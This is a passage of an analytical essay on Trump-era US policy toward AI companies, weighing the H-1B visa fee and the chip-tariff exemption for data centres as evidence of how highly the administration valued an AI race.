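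The fee is therefore fairly weak evidence that Trump was willing to harm the leading AI laboratories. The fact that his administration apparently did not exempt them is better evidence. The proclamation lets the Homeland Security Secretary waive the fee for a person, company or industry if that serves the national interest. Waiving it for AI researchers would have cost the treasury very little, because by September 2026 the government had approved just over 700 petitions with the payment, which implies total revenue of about $70 million. Yet Munis describes the leading AI companies as paying the fee, which suggests that they had no general exemption.

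### When a cheap policy is politically expensive

Skilled immigration divides Trump's supporters. Rahman reports that Trump has called the H-1B visa "a great program", while immigration hard-liners want tighter limits. In November 2025, Trump told Fox News that the country lacked certain talents, so he understood at least part of the case for admitting foreign specialists. The obstacle to admitting them may have been his own voters' reaction.

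Suppose that exempting AI researchers would raise the country's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. If the exemption would lose the president support that he values at $2 billion, refusing it implies that he values winning at no more than $2 trillion, the same ceiling as the halt to wind farms implies. But if he fears that the exemption would split his party, and values that loss at $50 billion, the ceiling rises to $50 trillion, and he might refuse even if he firmly believed in a decisive prize.

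A broad increase in skilled immigration could well be that divisive, but a waiver for a few thousand AI researchers probably wouldn't be, especially since Trump promised in his proclamation that companies could still hire "the best of the best". The best researchers can sometimes use other visas, so they have less need of a waiver. Officials may also have worried that some recruits would spy for China, though a high fee is a poor way to screen for spies.

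### The tariff exemption for data centres

AI companies got a much better deal on tariffs. In January 2026, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips but exempted those imported for American data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) found that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country largely untaxed in the first half of the year. If the tariff had applied to all of them, importers would have owed about $36 billion in six months, or $72 billion a year at that pace.

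That is more than 200 times the initial investment in the Genesis Mission, and it doesn't appear in any budget as spending. Calling the whole amount a subsidy would be misleading, because most of these goods were not subject to such a tariff before 2026 either. But Trump imposes tariffs on a wide range of goods, and here he gave up revenue and some protection for American manufacturers to keep data centres cheap. The exemption is some evidence that he gives AI a high priority, but only weak evidence of belief in a decisive prize, since it also pleased powerful companies and supported a construction boom.

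The exemption may not last. A review that could end it was due on July 1 but had not appeared by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). By then the administration was preparing new tariffs that could cover servers, as Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reports. In October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimated that extending the tariffs to data centres would cost the country about $180 billion a year. That is two and a half times the $72 billion above, so the trade group must be counting more equipment, faster growth, higher rates or wider economic losses.

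Even a smaller effect would outweigh most of what the government does to speed up construction. Suppose that imported equipment makes up half of the four companies' $740 billion, and that a 25 percent tariff raises its price by the full 25 percent. The $370 billion they spend on it would buy equipment that cost $296 billion before the tariff. The $74 billion difference is twice the investment that the faster permits brought forward.

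A government that believed in the prize might still impose such a tariff to get chip factories built at home, where a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could not cut off their output. But factories take years to build, while the tariff would make data centres more expensive immediately. The tariff would therefore be a serious mistake unless the government expected a long contest.

Trump exempted data centres from the chip tariff but apparently did not exempt AI researchers from the visa fee, although both exemptions would have helped the same companies. The most likely reason is that few voters care where servers come from, while many of his supporters care strongly about immigration. He also restricted wind power, which his supporters dislike, despite AI's demand for electricity. Trump helped AI companies when doing so would lose him few supporters and held back when it might have lost him more.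 A president who expected AI to bring permanent victory or defeat would probably have taken a few more political risks.
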